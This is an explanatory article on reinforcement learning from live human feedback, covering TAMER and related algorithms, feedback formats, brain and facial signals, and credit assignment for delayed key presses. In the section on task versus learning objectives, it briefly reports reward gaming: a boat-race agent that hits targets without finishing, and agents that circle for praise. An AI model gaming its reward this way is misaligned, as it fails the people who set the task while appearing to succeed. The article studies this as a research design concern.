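# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with live participants: design choices and confounds

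## How an agent learns from a person who watches it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A programmer usually writes the reward as a formula, but in reinforcement learning from live human feedback, a person supplies it. A participant, called the trainer, watches the agent act and signals approval or disapproval with a key, a slider or a spoken word, and the agent changes its behaviour in response. This signal is called evaluative feedback because it grades what the agent did without showing what it should have done. The software converts the signal into a positive or negative number, called human reward.

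*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes an early example, Cobot, a software agent in a text-based online world whose users jointly created its reward. The method appeals to researchers because people can train an agent without being able to program or do the task themselves. For example, many people who cannot fly a helicopter can see when one is flying badly.

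### A robot that must find water

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks, train "Kermitbot", a simulated robot frog in a maze of 30 cells, to find water as fast as possible. About every 800 milliseconds the robot moves up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. The shortest route from the start takes 19 moves. The trainer has two keys, worth +1 and −1.

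The state is the agent's situation, here the cell it occupies, so there are 30 states. An action is one of the four moves. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can specify one action ("in this cell, go right") or give each action a probability ("right half the time, up half the time").

Suppose for a moment that a programmer supplies the reward: 0 for the move that reaches the water and −1 for every other move. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

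return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A robot that starts three moves from the water and goes straight to it collects rewards of −1, −1 and 0. Its return is −2 with γ = 1 and −1.9 with γ = 0.9. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic, meaning that only the first move counts, so its return is −1. Under this coded reward, a myopic agent cannot identify a good first move from that cell, because a step toward the water and a bump into the wall both score −1.

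Three further quantities measure how good a state or an action is. Keep γ = 1, and let the robot be unreliable in that one cell, so that half the time it moves towards the water and half the time it bumps into the wall. After leaving the cell it goes straight to the goal. The action value Q is the return to expect from taking a particular action and following the policy afterwards. For the move towards the water, Q = −2. The state value V is the return to expect from the state when the policy makes the choice. On average the robot wastes one move before it gets out of the cell, so V = −3. A bump costs one move and leaves the robot in the same place, which gives Q = −1 − 3 = −4. The advantage is the difference between the two values,

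A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where s is the state and a the action. It comes to +1 for the move towards the water and −1 for the bump. It tells how much better or worse an action is than what the agent would achieve on average from there.

### The loop between trainer and agent

With a trainer watching, the robot picks a move and makes it. Wheel tracks mark the cells it has left and its eyes point the way it last went, so the trainer can see what it just did. The trainer can press the forward slash for reward, which flashes the screen blue, press "z" for punishment, which flashes it red, or press nothing. Rapid presses send a stronger signal. The software then has to determine which move the press was for, a problem called credit assignment. For Kermitbot, it looked back between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds from the key press. The learning algorithm then updates its estimates, and the robot uses them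 to choose its next move. The trainer sees a change, or sees none, and responds to that.

This last step makes the trainer part of the system. One of Knox and Stone's participants reported afterwards that the robot had hardly reacted to the reward key and that only punishment worked. The participant and the algorithm had been adapting to each other.

The updating step can take many forms. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a simple and influential one called TAMER. TAMER uses supervised learning to train a model that predicts human reward. Each training example is a state and an action, labelled with the reward the person gave for that pair. In every state, the agent then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

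In a simplified version, the agent stores one prediction for each move in each cell, and all predictions start at 0. The trainer rewards a move to the right, so the label is +1 and the error is 1 − 0 = 1. With a step size of 0.2, as in the Kermitbot experiments, the prediction rises to 0.2. A second reward for the same move gives an error of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and raises the prediction to 0.36. One punishment for bumping into the wall lowers the prediction for that move from 0 to −0.2. The robot then goes right in that cell until the trainer's feedback gives another move the highest prediction.

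TAMER never adds up future reward. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer has already thought about where a move leads before judging it, so the judgement can serve as a direct label. A TAMER agent only has to assign credit within a short window before the key press, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner may have to spread credit for one late reward over its whole history. The agent's model of the trainer's reward function, Ĥ, also doesn't have to reproduce the numbers given by the true function, H. The agent behaves as the trainer wishes as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in each state in the same order as H. The agent mostly explores new actions without a separate mechanism, because punishment eventually pushes a bad action below some alternative in the ranking.

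A model of this kind can represent a policy but not the goal behind it. If someone blocks the corridor that Kermitbot has learned to use, nothing in the model indicates that the goal was to reach water. The trainer must then teach the detour move by move, and the agent may never try a good action that the trainer does not know about.

Later systems have kept the loop but changed parts of it. In *GUIDE* (2024), the agent works from images, the trainer gives a continuous rating at each decision step, and the software combines the ratings with occasional rewards from the environment. Meanwhile, a second neural network learns to predict the ratings and eventually takes the trainer's place.

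### Live feedback, recordings and comparisons

Live feedback affects what the agent does next, so each trainer sees a different history, partly of their own making. Some experimenters avoid this by having people grade recordings instead. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 volunteers judge the same five-minute videos of Pac-Man, which the experimenters had played themselves. Everyone graded identical moves in identical situations, so nobody's data could look better merely because that person had watched a better player. However, no volunteer could see whether their feedback improved Pac-Man's play. The findings apply to live training only to the extent that people judge a live learner as they judge a recording.

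The phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" now usually refers to training language models rather than agents that learn from a person watching them. In the basic recipe that Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences, fit a reward model to them, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the score that the reward model gives. People typically see two outputs and say which is better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that they are asked to compare because reward values are inconsistent. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that this format is now so common that many people take the whole field to mean learning from preferences.

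A standard formula links the comparisons to a score. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

Scores of 1 and 0 give a probability of about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

Lambert counts TAMER among the first papers with an approach similar to modern RLHF. But a person comparing two finished texts doesn't have to keep up with a moving agent, and it is clear which text their answer refers to. An experimenter may therefore learn little from results about such labellers about people who press keys while watching a robot move.

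Recent work has begun to combine the two traditions. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) took live ratings from 50 people who had trained *GUIDE* agents and converted them into comparisons, recording which of two moments in the same five-second window the trainer had rated higher. In three visual games, agents performed better with reward models trained on these comparisons than with models fitted to the raw ratings, provided the feedback was of good quality. Combining the models of many trainers made the method less dependent on any one trainer. The study used only previously collected feedback, so it did not test how trainers would respond to the resulting agent.

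### The task objective and the learning objective

Kermitbot's trainers wanted the robot to reach the water quickly. This was the task objective, which the robot has no access to. The algorithm maximises a learning objective, such as the discounted sum of the human reward that its model predicts. An agent can do very well on the learning objective and still fail at the task, so Knox and Stone distinguish two levels of performance: how well the agent maximises its learning objective, and how well the resulting behaviour serves the task objective.

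An agent can earn high reward without doing its intended task, whether the reward is coded or given by a person. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent that was supposed to win a boat race. Its reward function gave points for hitting targets along the track, and the most rewarding policy it found was to keep hitting targets without racing to the finish. Similarly, an agent that adds up praise may collect more by circling through cells the person likes than by reaching the goal (a "positive circuit").

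A rising curve of human reward doesn't show that an agent has learned the task, so researchers have to measure task performance separately, as Knox and Stone did by counting steps to the water. When an agent does poorly on that measure, its algorithm may have maximised the objective badly, or the objective itself may have been wrong. Knox and Stone largely ruled out the first explanation by keeping the maze small. Their main algorithm planned ahead with TAMER's reward model, recalculating the value of all 30 states about 40 times for every move the robot made. Its behaviour was close to the best possible for whatever objective they set, so they could attribute differences between their conditions to the objective.

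### Four readings of a positive signal

Every learning objective contains an assumption about what the trainer means. When someone presses the reward key as Kermitbot moves right, an algorithm can interpret the keypress in at least four ways.

- It is a reward to be added up, and the agent looks for behaviour that will collect as much of it as possible over time.
- It is a label for an action, a grade that already allows for the consequences, and the agent picks the action with the best predicted grade, as in TAMER.
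- It is evidence about the right policy, and the agent raises its estimate of the probability that moving right is correct here, as in the algorithm of Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*.
- It is an advantage, a statement that the move was better than the agent's usual behaviour, and the agent makes that move more likely, as in COACH, the algorithm of MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

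Under the third reading, the probability that an action is good in a given state is C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), where C is the probability that a piece of feedback is correct and Δ is the number of positive signals minus the number of negative ones for that action in that state. With C = 0.7, the value that Cederborg and colleagues chose, one press of the reward key gives a probability of 0.70, and a second raises it to 0.84.

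The readings imply different results once the trainer stops giving feedback. Suppose Kermitbot now always moves right in that cell, and its satisfied trainer has stopped pressing. If the software records silence as zero, an agent that adds up reward now earns less for the same good behaviour. The original TAMER algorithm makes no update without feedback, so its prediction doesn't change. In the policy formula, Δ doesn't change either. On the advantage reading, silence is the correct feedback, because moving right is now the robot's usual behaviour and so has an advantage of zero.

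The first of the four has the least support as a description of how people give feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, cite behavioural evidence that trainers do not typically give reward one step at a time as a coded function would. Cederborg and colleagues argue that giving feedback as a quantity to maximise would also take trainers far more effort than judging whether a move was good, because they would have to keep track of totals to make sure the penalty for a mistake exceeded the praise for all the good moves that later repair it.

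### How a person differs from a coded reward function

A coded reward arrives immediately after every action and has the same value whenever the same thing happens. Human feedback differs from this in four ways.

A person's feedback arrives after the action it refers to, usually 0.2 to 0.8 seconds later according to MacGlashan and colleagues. Kermitbot makes at most one more move in that time, but the wheeled robot in their own study chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a key press could refer to an action chosen 6 to 24 decisions earlier.

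People who watch an agent often give no feedback. The volunteers who judged Pac-Man gave none 30% of the time on average, even though the game paused after each move to let them answer.

Trainers' ratings are inconsistent. When Ji and Chen plotted the *GUIDE* ratings, they found that trainers had given widely different scores to similar-looking stretches of behaviour, most clearly in the two games that demanded longer exploration. They attribute this to standards that shift during training, so that trainers praise wandering early on but not later. The plots fit that explanation, but they would also fit inattention, or differences that mattered to the trainer but that the image-comparison software didn't detect.

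Trainers also react to how the learner has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog whose moves were in fact scripted. People tended to praise a step if the dog had behaved badly until then, and to criticise the same step if it had behaved passably or well. This conflicts with TAMER and Policy Shaping, which both assume that a judgement depends only on the state and the action.

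## Choosing how participants give feedback

How participants give feedback affects what number reaches the algorithm, how often it arrives and what errors it contains. Knox and Stone gave Kermitbot's trainers two keys, but they could have given them a slider, asked them to compare pairs of clips or filmed their faces. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) sorts feedback channels by how deliberately people use them. Explicit feedback is a button press or a simple spoken phrase. Implicit feedback comes from social cues such as facial expressions, and intrinsic feedback comes from biological signals that people mostly don't control, such as brain activity.

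### Keys, and presses that add up

Pressing a key worth +1 or −1 is quick, so trainers can send many signals. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, trained TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario for up to 15 minutes. The researchers analysed 207,097 key presses, or roughly 28 a minute per trainer on average, though trainers gave much less feedback later in the session.

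A single press doesn't show how strongly the trainer approves or disapproves, so TAMER adds up the presses that refer to the same move. Two presses of the reward key give a label of 2, and Kermitbot's prediction for that move rises from 0 to 0.4, instead of the 0.2 it would reach after one press. But the number of presses also depends on how fast the trainer taps and how long the move lasts, so a fast tapper may look more enthusiastic than a slow one who approves just as much.

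Li and colleagues tested whether the size of the summed presses matters by retraining agents from the recorded sessions, once with the sums and once with only their sign. Both sets of agents improved at first and then got worse, because trainers moved on from teaching Mario to run right to teaching extras such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. Only the agents trained on the sums recovered. Two confounds weaken this as evidence for letting presses add up. First, the summed labels also contained TAMER's estimate of how likely each press was to refer to each move, and reducing them to a sign removed that too. Second, the recorded games came from agents that had learned from the summed presses, so the sign-only agents were learning from situations that their own behaviour had not produced.

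GUIDE's trainers gave continuous ratings by hovering a mouse over a scale. This produces more readings than judgements, because a mouse that stays still for ten seconds keeps sending the same rating, whether the trainer still means it or has looked away.

### Two buttons or a scale from 0 to 10

Researchers have often avoided wide scales because they expect people to use them inconsistently. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) measured how inconsistent people are. The researchers recruited 90 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them three-second clips, each containing one move by a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half clicked "good" or "bad", and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. After 100 clips, the same 100 played again unannounced, so the researchers could count how often a person gave the same clip the same answer.

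| Format and standard of agreement | Same answer the second time | Expected from random clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column is calculated for a person who picks every answer equally often. Even with two buttons, people contradicted themselves on almost a quarter of the clips, in a task that Yu and colleagues chose because it was easy to understand. People were as consistent on the scale as with the buttons only if a 5 and a 7 count as the same answer. That standard is lenient, but random clicks would meet it less often than they would match on two buttons, so the scale was not simply noisier.

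Workers' standards also drifted. Although the robot behaved identically in both showings, the average answer shifted noticeably from the first to the second for 74 of the 90 workers, more often upwards than downwards. The shift was statistically significant for 15 of the 45 workers using buttons and 27 of the 45 using the scale. Workers differed from each other even more. A typical worker's pattern of answers differed significantly from those of 58% of the others in the button group and 84% in the scale group.

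Yu and colleagues then checked how well the answers tracked three quantities computed from the task's coded reward: the relative value of each action, its rank among the alternatives, and its advantage. These correspond to how TAMER, Policy Shaping and COACH interpret feedback. The two formats did not differ significantly on any of the three. The scale didn't take longer either, as both groups needed about half an hour for the instructions and the 200 clips, or roughly seven answers a minute.

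The researchers trained one TAMER agent from each person's recorded answers and ran it ten times on the real robot to see which format trains better agents. For the raw scale, they subtracted 5 from each answer because TAMER performs poorly without negative numbers. This treats everyone's 5 as neutral, so a generous person who never answers below 6 would never punish the robot.

A filter called STEADY works out each person's dividing line between approval and disapproval from that person's own answers. It sorts the first 20 answers into a high group and a low group, split at the average. It then puts each new answer into whichever group keeps the two groups further apart. The high group counts as approval and the low group as disapproval, and answers at the far ends carry more weight. A 6 can therefore count as disapproval from one trainer and approval from another.

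On a task scored from −50 to 14, agents trained with STEADY averaged 4.22 points higher than agents trained with the two buttons and 5.12 points higher than agents trained on the raw scale. The raw scale therefore did about 0.9 points worse than the buttons, so the scale helped only after the software had adjusted for how each person used it. Yu and colleagues developed and tested the filter on the same data, and their trainers never saw an agent respond to their feedback. The advantage might be smaller with new trainers and a live learner.

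### Rating a clip or choosing between two

In the next two formats, the person watches a short clip of several moves and judges it as a whole. The software prompts the person for each judgement, whereas a trainer who uses keys chooses when to give feedback.

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask for one of n classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Their algorithm fits a reward model that predicts a reward for every move, adds these up over the clip (with discounting), and rescales the totals so that the worst clip so far has R = 0 and the best has R = 1. Boundaries b₀ = 0, b₁, …, bₙ = 1 divide this range into classes. The model's probability that the person will choose class i is

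Q(i) = exp(−k(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R − bⱼ)(R − bⱼ₊₁)),

where k is larger for people whose ratings are less noisy. The product in the exponent is negative only when R lies between the two boundaries, so the class that contains R gets the highest probability. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss. For each clip this is −log Q(c), where c is the class the person actually chose, and the total loss is the sum over all clips.

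Suppose a person has rated ten clips of Kermitbot: four "bad", four "neutral" and two "good". The algorithm sorts the clips by predicted total and places b₁ halfway between the fourth and fifth and b₂ halfway between the eighth and ninth. Say this gives b₁ = 0.4 and b₂ = 0.8. For a clip with R = 0.6 and k = 10, the three exponents are −1.2, 0.4 and −0.8, and the probabilities are 0.13 for "bad", 0.67 for "neutral" and 0.20 for "good". If the person rated the clip "neutral", the loss is 0.41. If they rated it "bad", the loss is 2.01, and training lowers the clip's predicted rewards. Because the boundaries follow the proportions of each person's ratings, a harsh rater gets a wider "bad" class, and in this respect the method resembles STEADY.

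For comparisons, the person picks the better of two clips, and the algorithm uses the formula from the previous section, known as the Bradley-Terry model. A clip's score r is the sum of the predicted rewards of its moves. Written in terms of the difference between the scores, the formula is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose clip A shows Kermitbot making three moves towards the water, with predicted rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and clip B shows it bumping into the wall and then making two aimless moves, with predicted rewards of −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The rewards add up to scores of 2 for A and 0 for B, so the predicted probability that the person picks A is P = 0.88. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the person's answer, which gives 0.13 if they pick A and 2.13 if they pick B.

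Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 10 would give the same probability as −8 and −10. People can therefore set their zero in different places without affecting the algorithm, but a person who sees two poor clips can't report that both are poor. White and colleagues argue that an agent trained this way may stop improving at mediocre behaviour, because the data don't show how far its behaviour is from what the person wants.

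The study compared ratings with pairwise comparisons, using 20 participants who trained simulated bodies to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving two-class ratings and 30 minutes making comparisons, in random order. Agents trained from ratings did about as well as those trained from comparisons, or better. Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and they found comparing more demanding. The difference in speed was largest for the runner, where the two clips often looked alike and a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. Because each comparison involves two clips, participants watched more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) but gave fewer answers. Groupwise comparisons use viewing time better, since putting four clips in order gives the results of six pairwise comparisons.

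The performance advantage of ratings is less certain than the difference in speed. It was most consistent among the top three non-expert participants on each task, and selecting people by their results can inflate a difference. The best number of rating classes is also unclear. When one of the researchers rated clips of the runner, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, but that test had only one expert rater and three runs per setting. With simulated teachers, adding classes helped on one task and hurt on another.

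An interface can also help people stay consistent. When a person scores a new clip, the screen in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows four clips they have already scored that are similar to it in predicted score or movement. The person can revise the old scores or skip a clip that is hard to judge. In a very small trial, about 300 scores were enough to train a good policy for a simulated button-pressing task.

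### Grading a comparison with a slider

A slider lets the person indicate how much better one clip is. In Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, participants compared two ways for a robot to serve a drink and moved a slider between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1, with 0 meaning no preference. The researchers assume that the slider position is proportional to the difference in reward until it reaches a threshold, beyond which the person pushes the slider all the way:

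slider = (r(A) − r(B)) / (α × δ), limited to the range from −1 to 1.

Here δ is the largest difference in reward between any two possible clips, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that difference at which this person moves the slider all the way to the end. Suppose δ = 10 and clip A is better by 3.5. A person with α = 1 moves the slider to 0.35, one with α = 0.7 moves it to 0.5, and one with α = 0.35 moves it to 1. Because the same preference can produce different slider positions, the algorithm has to estimate α along with the reward function.

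Wilde and colleagues ran two experiments, with 18 and 14 people. Each person answered ten questions with the slider and ten by choosing A, B or "about equal". The reward functions learned from slider answers were significantly better at predicting ten further answers. But those further answers were also slider positions, so the main test used a format that only the slider condition had trained on. When participants watched the robot's learned behaviour, they did not rate it significantly higher after using the slider. They also found the three-option format easier to use and no less expressive.

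This is weak support for the slider if the experimenter cares about the final behaviour. Better predictions of slider answers may not change which behaviour ranks highest, and Wilde and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple to reveal a difference.

### What finer answers cost

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. A scale from 0 to 10 can carry up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, and a slider with 21 positions about 4.4. People's answers carry less information because they are noisy. After pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the slider noise at 0.35, which is more than three steps. On that estimate, about a third of answers land more than 0.35 away from where the person's preference would put them, and adding more positions would add very little information.

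Averaging over many answers removes this kind of noise but not systematic differences between people. If one trainer's 7 is another's 5, a reward model trained on their pooled answers will reflect differences between the trainers as well as the agent's behaviour. These differences can also confound experiments. If the generous raters happen to be in one condition, its agents receive more positive reward for the same behaviour. Metz and colleagues describe the underlying tension between expressiveness, which helps people communicate what they want, and learnability, which the algorithm needs to turn the input into an update.

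An experimenter can account for differences in how people use a rating scale by estimating each person's use of it, as STEADY does, or by keeping only the order of each person's answers, as Ji and Chen did when they converted live ratings into comparisons. Both methods need several answers from each person, because a few low ratings could come from a harsh trainer or from one who happened to see bad behaviour.

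### Facial expressions

Some researchers hope to get feedback from people without having them press anything. Li and colleagues filmed their museum visitors for this purpose. They told some trainers that their facial expressions would also train Mario, and showed some a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of family or friends in the same room. But every live agent learned only from key presses.

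The researchers then trained a neural network to predict which key a trainer had pressed from two seconds of video around the key press, and tested it on videos of other trainers. It was right 66% of the time for trainers with neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, 70% with the instruction, 73% with the leaderboard and 78% with both. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The accuracy therefore depends partly on the experiment's design, since people exaggerate their expressions when they believe their face matters.

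When Li and colleagues replayed the recorded sessions with the predicted feedback instead of the real key presses, agents in the first three conditions did only slightly better than agents given random feedback. In the condition with both the instruction and the leaderboard, agents scored about 10, compared with about 20 for agents that received the correct sign of every key press. Finishing a level was worth 100 points, so neither score reflects good play.

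The replay was also easier than real use would be. The network only had to interpret the face at moments when the trainer had pressed a key, so the key presses still determined when the agent received feedback. A system without keys would have to find those moments itself and ignore smiles unrelated to Mario.

### Brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a person notices an error, the recording typically shows a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive peak after 200 to 500. Researchers call this pattern an error-related potential. A classifier checks the recording for it and outputs the probability p that the person saw an error.

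Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turned this probability into a reward of 1 − p and added it to the ordinary task reward. If the classifier gives an 80% probability that the person saw an error, the agent receives 0.2. They used existing recordings from 12 people, and for most of them the classifier was right 70% to 90% of the time. A simulated robot arm trained with this signal picked up and placed an object in 39% of late test runs. The arm never succeeded with only rewards for success and penalties for collisions, and it succeeded 54% of the time with a detailed reward written by programmers. A noisy error signal can therefore make up for much of a missing reward function, but the study didn't test whether people can train this arm by watching it, because the 12 participants had been watching a different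 robot.

The weight the algorithm gives to the brain signal also matters. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a robot arm's average success rate was 22% without the signal, 37% with a weight of 0.3 and 14% with a weight of 0.5. The results varied too much to establish the best weight, but an experimenter can't assume that giving human input more weight is better.

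Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses infrared light to measure changes in blood flow in the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but the signal lags 5 to 7 seconds behind events. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people who watched or controlled agents in three tasks. Their classifiers used 5- to 7-second windows of data, with a new window starting every 1 or 2 seconds. That gives 30 to 60 readings a minute, although neighbouring readings share most of their data. The average F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 67% for distinguishing good from bad performance and 46% for distinguishing three levels of performance. Adding a small sample of a new person's data raised these averages by 17% and 41% respectively, so a participant would need a calibration session before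 training an agent.

A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used such recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot arm. The arm learned faster when the algorithm added the decoded signal to its action values (Q), but adding it to the reward made little or no difference. The gain shrank when the researchers corrupted the decoded signal, which suggests that the signal was responsible. But the decoder had learned to predict how close the robot's actions were to those of a near-optimal program, and a participant might have disagreed with that standard. The method therefore hasn't been shown to convey what a person wants when that differs from what the programmers already know.

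Brain signals can also contribute to a reward without anyone judging an agent. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded EEG from people driving in a simulator while the car ahead braked without warning. They trained a network to predict from the view of the road whether a driver's brain would respond strongly, and penalised a self-driving agent when the network predicted a strong response. The agent became better at avoiding collisions, without needing brain recordings while it learned. However, the sample was selective, because the researchers excluded 12 of their 32 recruits for motion sickness or lack of engagement.

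### Matching the channel to the task and the trainer

Some feedback channels are too slow for an agent that has to keep moving. In White and colleagues' study, a rating took about 4 seconds and a comparison about 7, including the time to watch the clips. An agent that moves every 800 milliseconds, like Kermitbot, would make five to nine moves while a person gave one answer. Keys or a hovering mouse are the practical choices for such an agent. Ratings and comparisons suit tasks where the agent can pause, or where people can judge recordings while the agent trains in the background.

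Two keys are a sensible default for participants who have little time to practise, and even six-year-olds used them at the museum. A scale from 0 to 10 is worth trying when each participant will give at least several dozen answers and the software adjusts for how that person uses the scale. Without the adjustment, Yu and colleagues' results favour two buttons. Comparisons are useful for pooling answers from many people, who may have different ideas of what counts as good, but they take longer when the clips look alike.

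Facial expressions are too unreliable to replace key presses for people who can press keys. Brain signals are easier to justify for participants who cannot easily move or speak, who may have no other way to give feedback. An experimenter who uses brain signals should plan for calibration and for excluding some participants, and should prefer EEG to fNIRS if the feedback must identify which of several quick moves was wrong.

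## Matching delayed feedback to the right action

A trainer's key press typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it is about, so the software has to estimate which action the trainer was judging. If the estimate is wrong, the agent may learn to repeat an action the trainer never praised.

### Where the range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds comes from

In the paper that introduced TAMER, Knox and Stone assumed that nobody can respond to an agent in less than 0.2 seconds. They based this lower limit on a 1984 study by William Hockley, who timed people as they searched a display or their memory for an item. The upper limit of 0.8 seconds doesn't follow from that study. *A Need for Speed* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016) reports that Hockley's average response times ran from 0.54 to 1.094 seconds, so the average in the slowest condition was above the limit.

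Knox and Stone used a range of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for the faster of their two tasks. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, used 0.2 to 0.8 seconds and credited that range to Knox's dissertation, *Learning from Human-Generated Reward* (2012). For Kermitbot, Knox and Stone chose 0.15 to 0.4 seconds, which starts below their earlier lower limit. Poole and Lee describe the best choice of delay distribution as largely unexplored. The familiar range is a sensible starting value, but it may not fit every task.

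Giving feedback also differs from searching a display in a response-time experiment, where people know when the clock starts and have to answer. A trainer must first notice that something deserves a response, and may wait to see how a move turns out or press early because the next move is obvious. Difficulty probably affects the delay too. When Hockley gave people more items to search for in memory, the fastest answers hardly changed but the slow ones became slower. An experimenter can measure the delay for a particular task by including obvious errors in the practice session, such as bumps into a wall, and timing the presses that follow.

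The delay also has to be measured from when the trainer sees the action, which may be later than when the software chooses it. Knox, Stone and Breazeal had this problem with Nexi, a wheeled robot that needed time to accelerate whenever it changed actions. Trainers could still be watching the end of the old action after the software had recorded the start of the new one, so feedback went to the wrong action. The researchers made each forward move or pause last 1.5 seconds and each turn 2.5 seconds, long enough for the trainer to see and judge it. When several actions had equal predicted reward, Nexi repeated its last action, which reduced the number of ambiguous changes. Knox was the only trainer, so the study doesn't show how well these adjustments work for people who don't know the algorithm.

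### Dividing one key press among several actions

TAMER doesn't have to pick a single action. It starts from a probability density f(x), which describes how likely each delay of x seconds is. Suppose a time step began t₁ seconds before the key press and ended t₀ seconds before it. The step's share of the feedback, called its credit, is the area under the density between those two times:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₀ to x = t₁.

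For the step still in progress, t₀ = 0. A step's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, assuming that every press is about exactly one step, so the credits for all steps add up to 1. If every delay within a range is equally likely, a step's credit is the fraction of the range that it covers.

Suppose an agent acts in steps of 100 milliseconds and the trainer's delay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. If the press comes just as a step ends, the two most recent steps get no credit because the trainer could not have reacted to them yet. The six steps before those each cover 0.1 seconds of the 0.6-second range, so each gets one sixth of the credit. If the press comes halfway through a step, seven steps share the credit. The middle five get one sixth each, and the first and last get one twelfth each.

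Kermitbot's moves last 0.8 seconds, and its feedback delays range from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds. If the trainer presses the key 0.3 seconds into a move, that move gets 60% of the credit because it covers delays from 0.15 to 0.3 seconds, or 0.15 seconds of the 0.25-second range. The previous move covers the rest of the range and gets 40%. A press in the first 0.15 seconds of a move counts entirely for the previous move, and a press after 0.4 seconds counts entirely for the current one. If trainers pressed at random moments, the software would split the credit for only about 31% of presses.

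The range of delays the software assumes can change which move gets credit. A press 0.5 seconds into one of Kermitbot's moves gives all the credit to that move. If the software assumed delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds instead, that move and the previous one would each get half. A trainer who took 0.6 seconds to respond would have meant the previous move, which gets no credit under the narrower range the software uses.

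The learning algorithm can use the credits in two ways. The original TAMER compares the human reward h with a weighted sum of its predictions for the recent steps:

error = h − Σ cᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where cᵢ is the credit for step i. It then adjusts the predictions in proportion to their credits. Later versions, including Kermitbot's, give each step its own label, which is the sum of its shares of all the presses.

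Suppose all of Kermitbot's predictions are 0, the step size is 0.2, and the trainer presses the reward key 0.3 seconds into a move. Under both methods, the prediction rises to 0.08 for the previous move and 0.12 for the current one. If this kept happening, the later method would bring the two predictions to 0.4 and 0.6. The original method would only bring their weighted sum to 1, so the prediction for each move would depend on other presses.

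If the trainer had meant to praise the previous move and the current one was a bump into the wall, the bump would have gained more credit than the good move. Such errors can cancel out over many presses, because a good move keeps receiving credit while the moves around it vary. When an agent acts many times a second, neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so crediting the wrong one may do little harm. Misplaced credit does more damage when the agent changes direction often or the trainer gives only a few signals.

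Knox and Stone tested the original method on Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. The car chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for trainers to label each one. Nineteen people trained agents. After the trainers had a practice session, their agents initially reached the top faster than a conventional reinforcement learner, so TAMER can evidently learn from feedback spread over several steps. But the study did not include a version of TAMER without credit assignment, so it doesn't show how much the delay density contributed.

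### Simpler ways to handle the delay

A fixed shift gives all the credit to the action taken d steps earlier. With steps of 100 milliseconds and d = 5, a press counts for the step that began about half a second before. If delays are spread evenly over six steps, the shift picks the right step for one press in six, while TAMER's density gives the right step one sixth of the credit for every press. Over many presses, the right step gets the same average credit from either method, but the density gives steadier results when there are few presses.

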